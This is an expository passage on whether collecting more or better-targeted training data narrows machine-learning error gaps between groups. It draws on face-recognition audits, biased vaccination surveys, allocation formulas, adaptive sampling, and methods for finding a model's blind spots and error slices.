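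### Faces

Ding and colleagues argue that adding data helps more when noise is close to zero, as in recognising faces. Income is uncertain even when we know someone's age, education and job, whereas a good photograph normally contains enough information to tell who is in it. If d is zero for every group, enough data will push all the error rates towards zero and close the gap between them. They cite IBM's report of a tenfold drop in errors on darker-skinned women after it retrained its face software. But IBM had collected a more diverse set of images, so we can't credit the improvement to volume alone.

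Current test results support part of this argument. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software from companies around the world. In his June 2026 talk *Face Recognition*, Patrick Grother of NIST said that, except in cases such as twins, a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is in the database, the stored photo isn't too old and the new image is genuine and of good quality.

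Outside these conditions there is some noise, and it can differ between groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page explains that poor lighting can hide the features of people with dark skin, and that a camera at a fixed height may photograph very tall or short people at a bad angle. More training images cannot restore information that a photograph lacks. Age has a similar effect. In Grother's figures, one 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when the earlier photo had been taken ten years before, in their early teens.

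False matches, in which the software decides that two different people are the same person, show much larger differences between groups even with good photographs. Grother gave these rates for an algorithm from March 2023, using the same cut-off for everyone and comparing people of the same sex, age group and country of birth:

| Group | False matches |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | about 1 in 16,000 |
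| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | about 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | about 1 in 72 |

The highest rate is more than 200 times the lowest, but the difference is only 1.4 percentage points. By the second measure, face recognition has come close to what Ding and colleagues predicted. Which measure matters depends on how many comparisons the system makes, because a small gap in the rate for one comparison can become a very large gap over many. If a shop compares each visitor with a list of 500 people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^500, where f is the rate for a single comparison. If everyone on the list is from the visitor's own group, that chance is about 3% for the young Polish men and over 99% for the older Nigerian women. This example is simplified, since a real list would be more mixed, the operator could raise the cut-off, and some algorithms do not search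 by making separate comparisons.

These errors have had serious consequences. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States as of March 2026. US regulators banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology in its shops for five years, citing more false matches in shops that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

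The NIST results cannot show whether more training data would close the remaining gaps, because NIST tests each algorithm as a black box and does not break down its figures by training set size. The results suggest that the mix of training images matters. NIST names under-representation in the training data as a possible cause of differences in false matches, and Grother noted that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

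### Large samples that lean one way

So far the extra rows have been a fair sample of the people the model will score. When they are not, a larger sample can make an analyst more confident in a wrong answer. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed in 2018 that the error of a sample average is exactly

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ,

where N is the size of the population, n the size of the sample and σ the standard deviation of the outcome, which measures how much it varies between people. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between being in the sample and having the outcome. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance and is tiny in a large population. If people with the outcome are more likely to take part, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high.

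In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) applied this identity to three surveys that asked American adults about COVID-19 vaccination. Official counts of first doses gave them a figure close to the truth, which survey researchers rarely have.

| Survey | Typical sample | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
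| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

For the Facebook survey, the square root is about 32 if N is 255 million adults, and σ is about 0.49 if 60% of them were vaccinated. An error of 0.17 then requires ρ to be 0.17 / (32 × 0.49), or about 0.011. Most researchers would ignore a correlation that small, but here the square root multiplies it by 32.

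Suppose 60% of adults are vaccinated, and they are about 2.2 times as likely to answer a survey as unvaccinated adults. Then 77% of respondents would be vaccinated, whether the survey had a thousand respondents or a million. Recruiting more people in the same way increases n but also increases ρ, so the error stays at 17 points.

Meanwhile, the usual margin of error keeps shrinking as the sample grows. For 250,000 responses it is roughly 0.2 points, even after allowing for the survey's weighting. A random sample of m people has a typical error of σ/√m, so we would expect an error of 17 points from a random sample of about (0.49/0.17)², or 8 people. Bradley and colleagues likewise estimate that the survey's effective sample size in April 2021 was less than 10. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* describes a similar case in India, where a survey with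 about 25,000 responses was wrong by 37 points on average and one with about 2,700 was wrong by 14.

The share of people without college degrees in the Facebook sample was nearly 20 percentage points too low, and the sample had only about half as many Black and Asian people as it should have had. People without degrees and Black people were less likely to be vaccinated, but weighting by race and education would not have removed all the error. The Household Pulse survey used such weights and was still wrong by 14 points. Axios–Ipsos recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who had none. Reweighting its answers using only the Facebook survey's variables increased its error by just 1 point, which suggests that recruitment mattered more than weighting.

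Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the Facebook survey, disagreed with this assessment in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They accepted that the survey overestimated vaccination but pointed out that Meng's identity applies only to estimating a population average, while they had designed the survey to follow changes and compare places. They calculated that a random sample would have needed nearly 4,000 people to rank states by vaccination rate as well as the survey did in late March 2021, and 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. They also noted that respondents may answer wrongly, in which case ρ no longer measures only who took part. Bradley and colleagues reply that the survey also exaggerated the growth in vaccination, but their own figures confirm that its ranking of the states was much better by May.

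A lender's records show repayment only for people who received loans, so they can overrepresent people who repay. Suppose 60% of applicants with a certain income and debt would repay, but loan officers, relying on impressions they never wrote down, were twice as likely to approve those who would repay as those who wouldn't. Then 75% of such borrowers in the records repaid. Training a model on more of these records would reduce the variance of its estimate, but the estimate would still centre on 75% instead of 60%. If the officers selected applicants this way only in group B, the model could overestimate repayment for that group alone and still rank applicants well within each group.

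This happens only if the outcome affects who enters the data. If the officers had chosen people only by their recorded income and debt, some kinds of applicant would be rare in the records, but the repayment rate among borrowers with the same income and debt would still be right. More rows would then help, though slowly for the rare kinds. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), which studies machine learning on passively collected data, concludes, much as Meng does, that adding more data is a very inefficient way to correct for flawed sampling.

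## Choosing how much data to collect from each group

A lender that buys records in the usual way gets each group in the proportion in which it occurs among past borrowers. It could instead choose the allocation, which is the share of the training set that comes from each group, and spend the same money on fewer records from group A and more from group B. How much group B gains depends on whether the model needs records from group B or could learn the same thing from any group's records.

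### A formula for what each group gains

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, put both possibilities into one formula. If n_g is the number of training rows from group g and n is the number from all groups together, the group's error is roughly

error in g = s²·n_g^(−p) + t²·n^(−q) + d.

The first term is error that shrinks only with rows from the group itself. Its size depends on s², and p sets how fast it shrinks. The second term shrinks with rows from any group, and q sets how fast. The limit, d, is the same as in the learning curves of Chen and colleagues, which lack the second term. In the basic version of the formula, s², t² and d can differ between groups, while p and q are the same for all.

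An extra year in a job might raise the chance of repayment equally in both groups, while group B repays slightly more often at every length of employment. A lender can then learn the effect of employment from anyone's records, but it needs group B's records to learn how much to add for that group. In a simple linear model of this kind, Rolf and colleagues find that the error from estimating the group's own adjustment shrinks in proportion to 1/n_g, so p is 1. If the lender trained a separate model for each group, other groups' rows would be useless and t would be 0. If group membership made no difference to the prediction, s would be 0 and the allocation would not matter.

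### The best split of a fixed budget

To find the average error in the population, multiply each group's error by its population share, w_g, and add up the results. When the total number of rows is fixed, the split affects only the first term of the formula. If a_g is group g's allocation, the lender therefore wants to minimise the sum of

w_g·s_g²·(a_g·n)^(−p)

over the groups. At the best split, moving one row from one group to another cannot lower the sum, so an extra row must be worth the same in every group. Differentiating shows that w_g·s_g²·a_g^(−(p+1)) is then equal for all groups, which means that

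a_g is proportional to (w_g·s_g²)^(1/(p+1)).

Suppose group B makes up 10% of applicants, both groups have the same s², and p is 1. The exponent is then one half. The square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.316 and 0.949, a ratio of 1 to 3, so group B should supply 25% of the data. With 1,000 rows and s² = 10, the first term of the formula comes to:

| Rows from A and B | Group A | Group B | Population average |
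|---|---|---|---|
| 900 and 100 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| 750 and 250 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.016 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Even a lender that cares only about its average error should collect a larger share of its data from group B than the group's share of the population. Group B has so few rows that each new one lowers its error a lot, which outweighs the group's small share of applicants. In this example, an equal split is no better on average than a proportional one, but it cuts group B's term to a fifth.

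The 25% figure is sensitive to the constants. If p were 0.5, group B's best share would be 19%, and as p approaches 0 it falls towards 10%. If s² were four times as large in group B, its best share would be 40%. Rolf and colleagues add that developers should ask why if the recommended share is far above a group's population share. The features or the type of model may suit the majority better, and changing them could then help more than collecting more data.

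### Five datasets

The researchers tested these ideas on five datasets, each divided into two groups.

| Dataset | Groups | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | animals, vehicles | whether the thing pictured moves by air or land |
| ISIC | patients aged 55 or over, younger patients | whether a skin lesion is malignant |
| Goodreads | history books, fantasy books | the rating that goes with a written review |
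| Mooc | students with at most secondary education, other students | whether a student earns a course certificate |
| Adult | women, men | whether income exceeds $50,000 |

For each dataset, they kept the number of training rows fixed and varied the split from all of one group to all of the other. The population average hardly changed over a wide middle range of splits, although the results for each group could change considerably. The average got much worse only near the extremes, for example when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the CIFAR-4 pictures. This suggests that a lender can often move the split towards the worse-off group with little harm to the average result.

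Rolf and colleagues also fitted the formula to the results, this time letting p and q differ between groups. According to the fitted values, increasing the number of animal pictures from 1,000 to 10,000 while keeping the total fixed would lower the first term for animals from about 14% to 5%. The same increase in women's records in Adult would lower the first term for women by only about 0.02 percentage points. The model could apparently have learned almost everything it did about women's incomes from men's records. The researchers warn against reading much into individual values, since quite different constants can fit the same results.

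The formula also assumes that extra data never makes a model worse, which was not true of the skin images. ISIC combines images from several studies, and the largest, SONIC, supplied 7,401 benign images and no malignant ones to a training set of 16,965. Leaving SONIC out made the model better at telling malignant from benign lesions in the other studies. The chance that it scored a random malignant lesion higher than a random benign one rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

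### Reweighting and worst-group training

A lender could try to get the same benefit from its existing records. One way is importance weighting, which multiplies each row's influence on training by its group's share of the population divided by the group's share of the data. If group B is 10% of applicants but has only 10 of the 1,000 rows, each of those rows gets a weight of 10. The weighted error is then right on average, but one unusual borrower in group B counts as much as ten people. If the lender collected 100 rows from group B instead, the error would still be right on average and would vary much less by chance.

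Another way is worst-group training, which researchers usually call group distributionally robust optimisation. It minimises the error of whichever group has the highest error, rather than the average error over all rows as in ordinary training. It also reuses existing rows, but it can produce a different model because its objective is different.

Rolf and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training at every split, but tried worst-group training only on the two image datasets. Importance weighting had little effect on Mooc and Adult and made the Goodreads results worse. On the image datasets, worst-group training reduced errors within groups more than importance weighting did. The methods helped most when one group had hardly any rows, and their advantage shrank once the split was close to the best one. The composition of the data affected performance most consistently. A lender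 that cannot collect more data may still gain from worst-group training, but the method seems to compensate only partly for a poor allocation.

### Estimating the split from a pilot sample

Nobody knows s² and p before collecting data, so Rolf and colleagues estimated them from a pilot sample of 2,500 Goodreads reviews in each genre. They then chose the split that, based on those estimates, should give the lowest error in the worse-off genre. They repeated this ten times with different pilot samples.

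On average, the estimated split did better for the worse-off genre than either equal or population shares, without raising the population average. But the recommendations varied widely. These are the lowest and highest shares that the ten pilots recommended for the same genre:

| Size of new training set | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 0.005% | 14% |
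| 40,000 | 0.002% | 82% |

When planning a training set eight times the size of the pilot, a developer might decide to collect almost nothing from a genre based on one random sample, and mostly that genre based on another. The researchers tested this only on Goodreads, their largest dataset, and they recommend treating such estimates as one signal among many.

### Sampling from whichever group does worst

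A lender can avoid committing to a split by buying records in small batches and deciding after each batch which group to sample next. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, propose a simple rule:

1. Measure the current model's loss for each group on a separate comparison set. (Loss is a numerical penalty for wrong or unsure predictions.)
2. Draw a new labelled row from the group with the highest loss.
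3. Adjust the model slightly to fit that row, and repeat.

The final model averages the settings from all the rounds. For models such as logistic regression, in which training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution, the worst group's loss provably approaches the lowest level any model of that type could achieve. After T rounds, its excess over that level is at most proportional to 1/√T, plus an allowance for errors in the comparison set. The allowance depends on the smallest group's sample size, so a lender needs a reasonable number of records from every group to know which is worst off.

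The experiments support the method as a way to train a model but provide less evidence about the value of new data. In tests on predicting cannabis use and local crime rates, the researchers used the same records for training, comparison and reporting. The worst group's loss fell, while the loss of other groups typically rose. In a larger test on 101,766 hospital records, they evaluated the model on patients who were not in the training data. The method predicted readmission better than ordinary training for the two oldest age groups.

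In simulations by Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021, *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*), always sampling from the group with the highest measured error often led to a poor split of the data between groups. Early measurements rest on very few rows, and a group that looks easy by luck may get no more rows to correct the mistake. Their method therefore adds a bonus for groups it has sampled little and requires a minimum number of rows from each, and it found the right split. Occasionally sampling a group at random also worked.

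When the task was to classify face photographs as male or female, adaptive sampling produced higher worst-group accuracy than either equal or natural proportions. The model did worst on Asian faces, which made up only 14% of the available pictures. On the Adult census data, adaptive sampling had a clear advantage over equal proportions only while the sample was small. White men had the lowest accuracy in that data and already made up 63% of the rows. Every sampling method approached about 80.5% accuracy for them, which is roughly the best this type of model can do even when trained on white men alone.

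A rule that keeps buying white men's records in this situation wastes money that could have improved predictions for others. Shekhar and colleagues suggest also tracking whether a group's accuracy is still rising, and switching to another group if it is not. In a simulation with one group that could not improve, this left worst-group accuracy about the same and raised the other group's accuracy by 4 points. Abernethy and colleagues suggest drawing some rows from the whole population instead of always from the worst-off group. They also object that Shekhar's proof assumes conditions that often fail in practice. One is that the best model for any group makes fewer errors on that group than on the others, which may be false when one group is much easier to predict.

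### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-known case of companies improving results for a poorly served group began with an audit of face software. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial products that classify faces as male or female. They assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of this group, compared with 4.4% of an existing US government benchmark.

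All three products had their highest error rates for women with darker skin, while error rates for men with lighter skin were between 0% and 0.8%. Results broken down only by sex or only by skin type would have partly hidden this pattern. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table gives the error rates for women with darker skin.

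| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies in the original audit also lowered their overall error rates, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they did not close the gap by making the software worse for everyone else. The photographs were the same in both years, so they had always contained enough information to classify most of these women correctly. Buolamwini and Gebru had already checked whether poor photographs explained the errors. They found the same pattern when they looked only at the South African photographs, which were consistent in quality.

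It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from new training data. IBM and Microsoft implied that more diverse data was important, but outsiders don't know what data any of the companies collected or whether they also changed their algorithms. The audit also put the companies under public pressure. Amazon and Kairos did worse than the audited companies in 2018, but without earlier results for them we can't tell how fast they were improving. The first paper described how the benchmark was built, so a company could also have tuned its software to similar photographs.

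The measured improvement in IBM's software depended heavily on the method of testing. IBM claimed a tenfold drop in errors on women with darker skin, which corresponds to an error rate of about 3.5%, but it counted only predictions with a confidence score above 99%. The independent test counted every prediction and found that the error rate had roughly halved.

Collecting such data can also harm the people it is meant to help. IBM later built a set of diverse faces from photographs on the website Flickr without giving the people pictured a chance to agree to this use. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can bypass consent or put a group under more surveillance.

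### Why balancing often changes little

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (December 2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues tested whether every dataset should be balanced, as the Gender Shades results might suggest. They used four datasets: handwritten digits coloured red or green, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, and online comments. They trained a model on a random part of each dataset, then retrained its last layer on eleven allocations, from 0% to 100% of one group in steps of ten points, while keeping the number of rows fixed. They repeated this for many ways of dividing the data into groups, including by sex, age, ethnicity and type of image.

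To measure sensitivity, they fitted a straight line to each group's accuracy as its share of the data rose. The slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14 on the three real-world datasets. A slope of 0.14 means that accuracy rises by 14 percentage points as the group goes from none of the data to all of it. The chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the retraining data included any. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the retraining data included none of them.

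Three common explanations did not predict which groups would benefit. Groups that were rare in the original training data did not consistently gain more. For example, patients with support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-ray data but did not benefit when their share was later increased. Groups also did not reliably gain more when the original model did badly on them or when one outcome was much more common than the other within the group. Researchers have also found that a group's share of intensive-care data did not predict how much it benefited.

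Alloula and colleagues propose a different explanation, the latent separation hypothesis. A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called a representation, which its last layer uses to make the prediction. If people from two groups with the same outcome have similar representations, the last layer can learn to make predictions for one group from the other group's data, but if the representations are far apart, it needs examples from both.

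The researchers measure separation by the total variation distance. Among people with the same outcome, this is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of people whose representations fall within any one set. It is 0 if the groups are distributed identically and 1 if they do not overlap.

They prove that when this distance is small, changing the allocation cannot change a group's accuracy much unless it also changes overall accuracy. Any last layer sorts representations into approvals and refusals. If the distance is at most ε, the groups' approval rates among people with the same outcome can differ by at most ε, so each group's accuracy is within ε of the overall figure. Two models trained on different allocations can therefore differ in their accuracy for one group by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracy. If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy differs by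 1 point, the group's accuracy can differ by at most 5 points.

This reasoning holds only if the groups have equal base rates or performance is measured by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on positive and negative outcomes. The experiments use balanced accuracy. For example, if two equally large groups have repayment rates of 90% and 10%, a model that approves everyone and a model that refuses everyone are both right half the time overall. But each group's ordinary accuracy differs by 80 points between the two models, however similar the representations are.

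The theorem is also less reassuring for a lender that already has a large gap. The hypothetical lender from earlier approved 90% of the people who would repay in group A and 60% of those in group B. Any representation that allows such decisions must have a distance of at least 0.3 between the groups' repayers, so under the theorem the allocation could have a large effect, but it need not. If the lender's errors are all noise, more rows from group B will not help, even though the groups are well separated.

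In the experiments, separation and sensitivity were strongly correlated across the datasets. They were still correlated when the researchers trained whole models from scratch, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93 depending on the set-up. Separation was usually larger for technical differences, such as the angle of an X-ray or the source of an image, than for demographic ones. To test whether separation causes sensitivity, the researchers trained a model to reduce separation. This lowered the distance by about 13% and the accuracy slope from 0.01 to 0.00, but the slope was so small to begin with that this is weak evidence.

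Alloula and colleagues then applied the method to two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Measured separation suggested balancing the data by imaging procedure and viewing angle first. Doing so raised average group accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect.

A developer can measure separation before deciding what data to collect, without training dozens of models on different splits. But the estimates are unreliable for small groups, and the smallest in the skin data had only 60 images. The researchers studied only binary predictions and coarse groups, such as white and non-white, so they may have missed effects on smaller groups. They also moved a fixed number of rows between groups rather than adding new ones. Developers can use the method to judge whether the allocation is likely to matter, but not to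 choose a particular split. The researchers also worry that institutions could use low separation as an excuse not to invest in data on marginalised groups.

### Whether balanced data misrepresent the population

Poe and El Mestari (2023), in *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning*, object to targeted collection even when it narrows a gap between groups. They argue that it produces a sample unlike the real population, and that accuracy measured on a test set built the same way is misleading. They add that developers who want to make groups look more alike might as well save their money and adjust the existing data.

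The lender can correct the overall error rate from a balanced test set by weighting each group's error rate by its share of the population. As Rolf and colleagues note, the population's error is this weighted average. If a model's error rate is 10% in group A and 20% in group B, a balanced test set gives 15%. If group B is 10% of applicants, the correct figure is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20%, or 11%. The larger test sample from group B still makes the estimate of that group's error rate more precise. The lender can weight the training rows in the same way if it wants the model to reflect the population.

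These corrections work if the lender samples at random within each group. If it looks specifically for people in group B who repaid, the data will exaggerate that group's repayment rate, and the lender will need to weight by outcome as well as by group. Reweighting existing data is also no substitute for collecting more. If the lender has records for only ten people in a group, reweighting them adds no information about anyone else, so estimates for that group will still have high variance.

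The objection is stronger when a developer chooses rows to equalise approval rates, as an experiment on the Adult data illustrates. Hasan and Pradhan (2024), in *Selective Data Expansion for Model Performance*, started with a model that predicted high incomes for women nearly 17 percentage points less often than for men. They then added rows from a pool in which women, and especially women with high incomes, were under-represented. Adding the whole pool, or a random fifth of it, did not change the gap. Adding equal numbers of men and women narrowed it modestly but reduced accuracy. Choosing rows so that the final training set was balanced narrowed the gap by 65%, to about 6 points, but cut accuracy by 6%.

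Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. In the Adult dataset, about 30% of men and 10% of women had high incomes, so a model that predicted everyone's income correctly would still have a gap of about 20 points between men and women in its rate of positive predictions. This gap can narrow without the model recognising more of the women who did earn a high income.

Hasan and Pradhan propose a more selective method, DataSift, which divides the pool into clusters, estimates which rows in a cluster would narrow the gap most, and adds a small batch of them. It then keeps or discards the batch and chooses the next cluster based on how the model changed. On Adult, adding 8% of the pool narrowed the gap substantially while preserving accuracy. Across all their datasets, they report that adding as little as 4% more data removed most of the unfairness and accuracy fell by at most 2.6%. The method can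 find useful rows that a quota would miss, but only if the pool already contains them.

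## Finding and filling blind spots in the data

To set a quota for group B or search a pool of records for useful rows, a lender has to know roughly where its model goes wrong. It may miss a blind spot that doesn't match any one group it monitors, such as young applicants with seasonal income. If its records have columns for age and type of income, the lender can find such gaps by counting the applicants in each combination. If no column describes the trait behind the errors, it has to look for what the errors have in common. If it has always refused a certain kind of applicant, it has no outcomes for them that could reveal an error.

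### Rare combinations of known attributes

In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) use patterns to describe gaps in a table. A pattern fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open. With three yes-or-no attributes, 1X0 means yes to the first, no to the third and either answer to the second. A pattern is uncovered if fewer rows match it than a threshold the analyst chooses. The researchers suggest around 30, a rule of thumb from statistics.

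Adding a condition to a pattern can never increase the number of matching rows, so every special case of an uncovered pattern is also uncovered. To avoid listing every special case, Asudeh and colleagues look for maximal uncovered patterns, which become covered if the analyst drops any one condition.

Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 borrowers and sets the threshold at 30.

| Seasonal income | Under 30 | Rents home | Borrowers |
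|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 400 |
| no | no | yes | 250 |
| no | yes | no | 80 |
| no | yes | yes | 180 |
| yes | no | no | 40 |
| yes | no | yes | 35 |
| yes | yes | no | 5 |
| yes | yes | yes | 10 |

There are 90 borrowers with seasonal income, 275 under 30 and 475 who rent, and the opposite answer is more common in each case. Every pattern with one condition is therefore covered, so a lender that checked each column separately would find no gap. Of the twelve patterns with two conditions, only 11X is uncovered, because just 15 borrowers under 30 have seasonal income. Dropping either condition gives a covered pattern, so 11X is maximal. The last two rows of the table are also uncovered, but they are special cases of 11X.

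This table has only 27 patterns, since each of its three attributes can be yes, no or open. With 13 such attributes, there would be about 1.6 million. The fastest search that Asudeh and colleagues propose adds conditions until it reaches an uncovered pattern, then drops conditions for as long as the pattern stays uncovered. If it reached 111 in the table, it would drop the last condition to get 11X and stop there, because dropping another would give a covered pattern. It can then skip every more general version of 11X, which must be covered, and every more specific one, which cannot be maximal. No search is fast in all cases, because the number of maximal uncovered patterns can grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

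A real dataset can have far more gaps than anyone could fill. In a sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes and a threshold of 50, the researchers found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns, but only about 40 were broad ones with just one or two conditions. They recommend having an expert remove impossible combinations, such as pregnant men, and then filling the broad gaps first. Because one new row can count towards several gaps, their method repeatedly picks the combination of values that matches the most remaining gaps.

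They also tested whether filling a gap improves predictions, using the COMPAS criminal records. The data included 100 Hispanic women. They set 20 aside for testing and trained decision trees on everyone outside the group plus 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 of the remaining women. With no Hispanic women in the training data, the model was right about fewer than half of the test women. Accuracy for this group rose as they added more, with smaller gains after about 40, while overall accuracy stayed at 76%.

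The size of this improvement is very uncertain. The test included only 20 Hispanic women, so one woman's result changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points, and an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. The label was also based on the number of prior offences rather than on what people did later. Still, the steady overall figure shows how an average can hide changes for a small group, since Hispanic women were only 1.5% of the data and their results could hardly affect it.

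Leaving out other groups reduced accuracy by different amounts. Accuracy was 39% for women of "other" races and 59% for men of "other" races when each group was missing from the training data. Asudeh and colleagues suggest that the men resembled people who were still in the data. This agrees with Alloula and colleagues' finding that a model can often learn about one group from another if their representations are similar. Counting rows doesn't measure this similarity, so a lender should test the model on an uncovered pattern before paying for data to fill it.

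Counting is harder when the data are photographs with no record of who is in them. A program's guesses can be unreliable. In *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets*, Mousavi, Shahbazi and Asudeh (2023) found that on one dataset only 8% of the people a well-known program labelled as women were women. They show paid workers a set of pictures instead and ask whether it contains anyone from the group. If the answer is no, they can rule out the whole set, and if it is yes, they split the set in half and ask again. This saves the most work when a group is rare, which is when labelling pictures one at a time would be slowest.

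### Errors made with confidence

When nobody knows which attribute matters, one option is uncertainty sampling, which collects the true labels of the cases the model is least sure about, those with scores near 0.5. It works well for finding errors near the model's decision boundary, but it rarely selects cases in a blind spot, where the model is wrong with high confidence.

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) calls a model's confident errors unknown unknowns. In the paper's example, a model learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour separates the two perfectly in these pictures, so the model may ignore everything else and confidently label a white dog as a cat. More pictures of black dogs would not correct this.

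Their method needs only the model's predictions and scores, not its training data. It starts with cases to which the model gave a chosen label, such as "cat", with a score above 0.65, and works in two stages:

1. Divide the cases into partitions whose members have similar features and similar scores. Each partition has a short description, such as the presence of certain words or image regions.
2. Ask a person for the true label of one case from each partition. Then keep choosing the partition with the highest sum of two numbers: the average payoff so far, which rises with the share of errors found, and a bonus that is larger for partitions with few checks.

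The second stage is a bandit algorithm, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The bonus stops the search from abandoning a partition after one unlucky draw. Each check removes a case, so a partition that was full of errors can run out of them. The method therefore gives less weight to old results from a partition as it empties.

In the experiment with cats and dogs, the algorithm often checked pictures of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, but checked white cats much less because the training data already included them. It found errors more efficiently than random checks, uncertainty sampling or looking for pictures unlike the training data. In all four datasets, confident errors were more concentrated in its partitions than in random partitions of the same sizes. However, the researchers had created three of the blind spots by removing certain kinds of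 example from the training data. The method works only if errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters, which is more likely when someone has removed a whole category.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that many confident errors are not blind spots. When a calibrated model gives a score of 0.9, it should be wrong 10% of the time. The hypothetical lender from earlier gave 120 people that score, and 12 of them defaulted. All 12 count as unknown unknowns, but the score already implied that many errors. Maurer and Bennette search instead for overconfidence, where errors are more common than the scores imply. If 30% of young seasonal workers with a score of 0.9 defaulted, the lender would have found a blind spot, because the score implies only 10%.

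They also show that a search can easily score well on the wrong measure. A later method had tried to improve on that of Lakkaraju and colleagues by rewarding errors spread across the data. Plain uncertainty sampling outscored this method on the method's own measure, on all four datasets used to test it, because uncertainty sampling found many low-confidence errors, which the measure rewarded.

### Slice discovery

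Newer methods try to describe a model's weak points as well as find them. A slice is a set of cases with a shared trait, and an error slice is one on which the model does unusually badly. A typical slice discovery method runs the model on labelled cases held out from its training and turns each case into a list of numbers that captures its content. It then groups cases that are similar in both content and kind of error. A person or a language model looks at each group and describes what its members have in common. A developer can use a description such as "stop signs in snow" to decide what data to collect.

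A description of where a model fails can be wrong even when it seems to fit a convincing group of errors. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people 40 slices, or groups of photographs, from an object detection model and collected 180 hypotheses about where it failed. They tested each hypothesis by measuring the model's accuracy on new photographs that matched it. People formed correct hypotheses more often with two slice discovery tools than with a random selection of errors, but the tools still often misled them. Hypotheses that fitted more of the pictures in a slice were no more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same slice differently. Finding 20 snowy stop signs that the model missed doesn't show that it misses most snowy stop signs, because it may recognise hundreds of others.

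A more recent test, in *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gives a rough estimate of how often discovered slices are real. Three experts at Apple examined the errors of several vision models and defined 42 slices, half of them for object detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the definitions. On object detection, the GH-ESD method proposed 102 slices, and 74% of them matched one of the experts' slices. An older method that combines descriptive tags proposed 3,666, of which 36% matched. A language model judged the matches. The researchers had replaced all errors outside the experts' slices with correct answers, so methods got no credit for finding something the experts had missed.

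GH-ESD does better partly because it checks each description before accepting it. A language model proposes descriptions of conditions that might cause errors, and a vision model scores how well each object fits them. GH-ESD keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. It rejected "very distant cars", for example, because the errors showed no consistent trend. A lender that suspects its model makes more errors on applicants with seasonal income could likewise check whether the error rate rises with the share of income that is seasonal.

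*CB-SLICE* looks for the cause of the errors inside the model. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) use models that first predict named concepts, such as hair colour, and then predict the label from those concepts. CB-SLICE has three steps:

1. Find the concepts that would change the model's wrong predictions most if their values were altered.
2. Group the errors by the model's predictions for those concepts.
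3. Describe each group by the concepts that do most to place cases in it.

The researchers tested whether methods could recover known error slices. For each known slice, they took the ten most typical cases from the discovered slice that matched it best and counted how many belonged to the known slice.

| Dataset | Known slices | CB-SLICE | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | birds on the "wrong" background | 83% | 62% |
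| CelebA | blond men, women with heavy makeup | 84% | 64% |
| MetaShift | cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 91% | 86% |

This measure counts only the best match for each known slice, so a method can score well despite many false alarms. Konforti and colleagues relied only on inspecting examples to judge the slices that matched no known group. Results vary between studies. Domino, the best rival in all three rows, found Waterbirds slices with 100% precision in the GH-ESD paper. The CB-SLICE researchers deliberately made the task harder by drawing validation pictures from the training data, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare.

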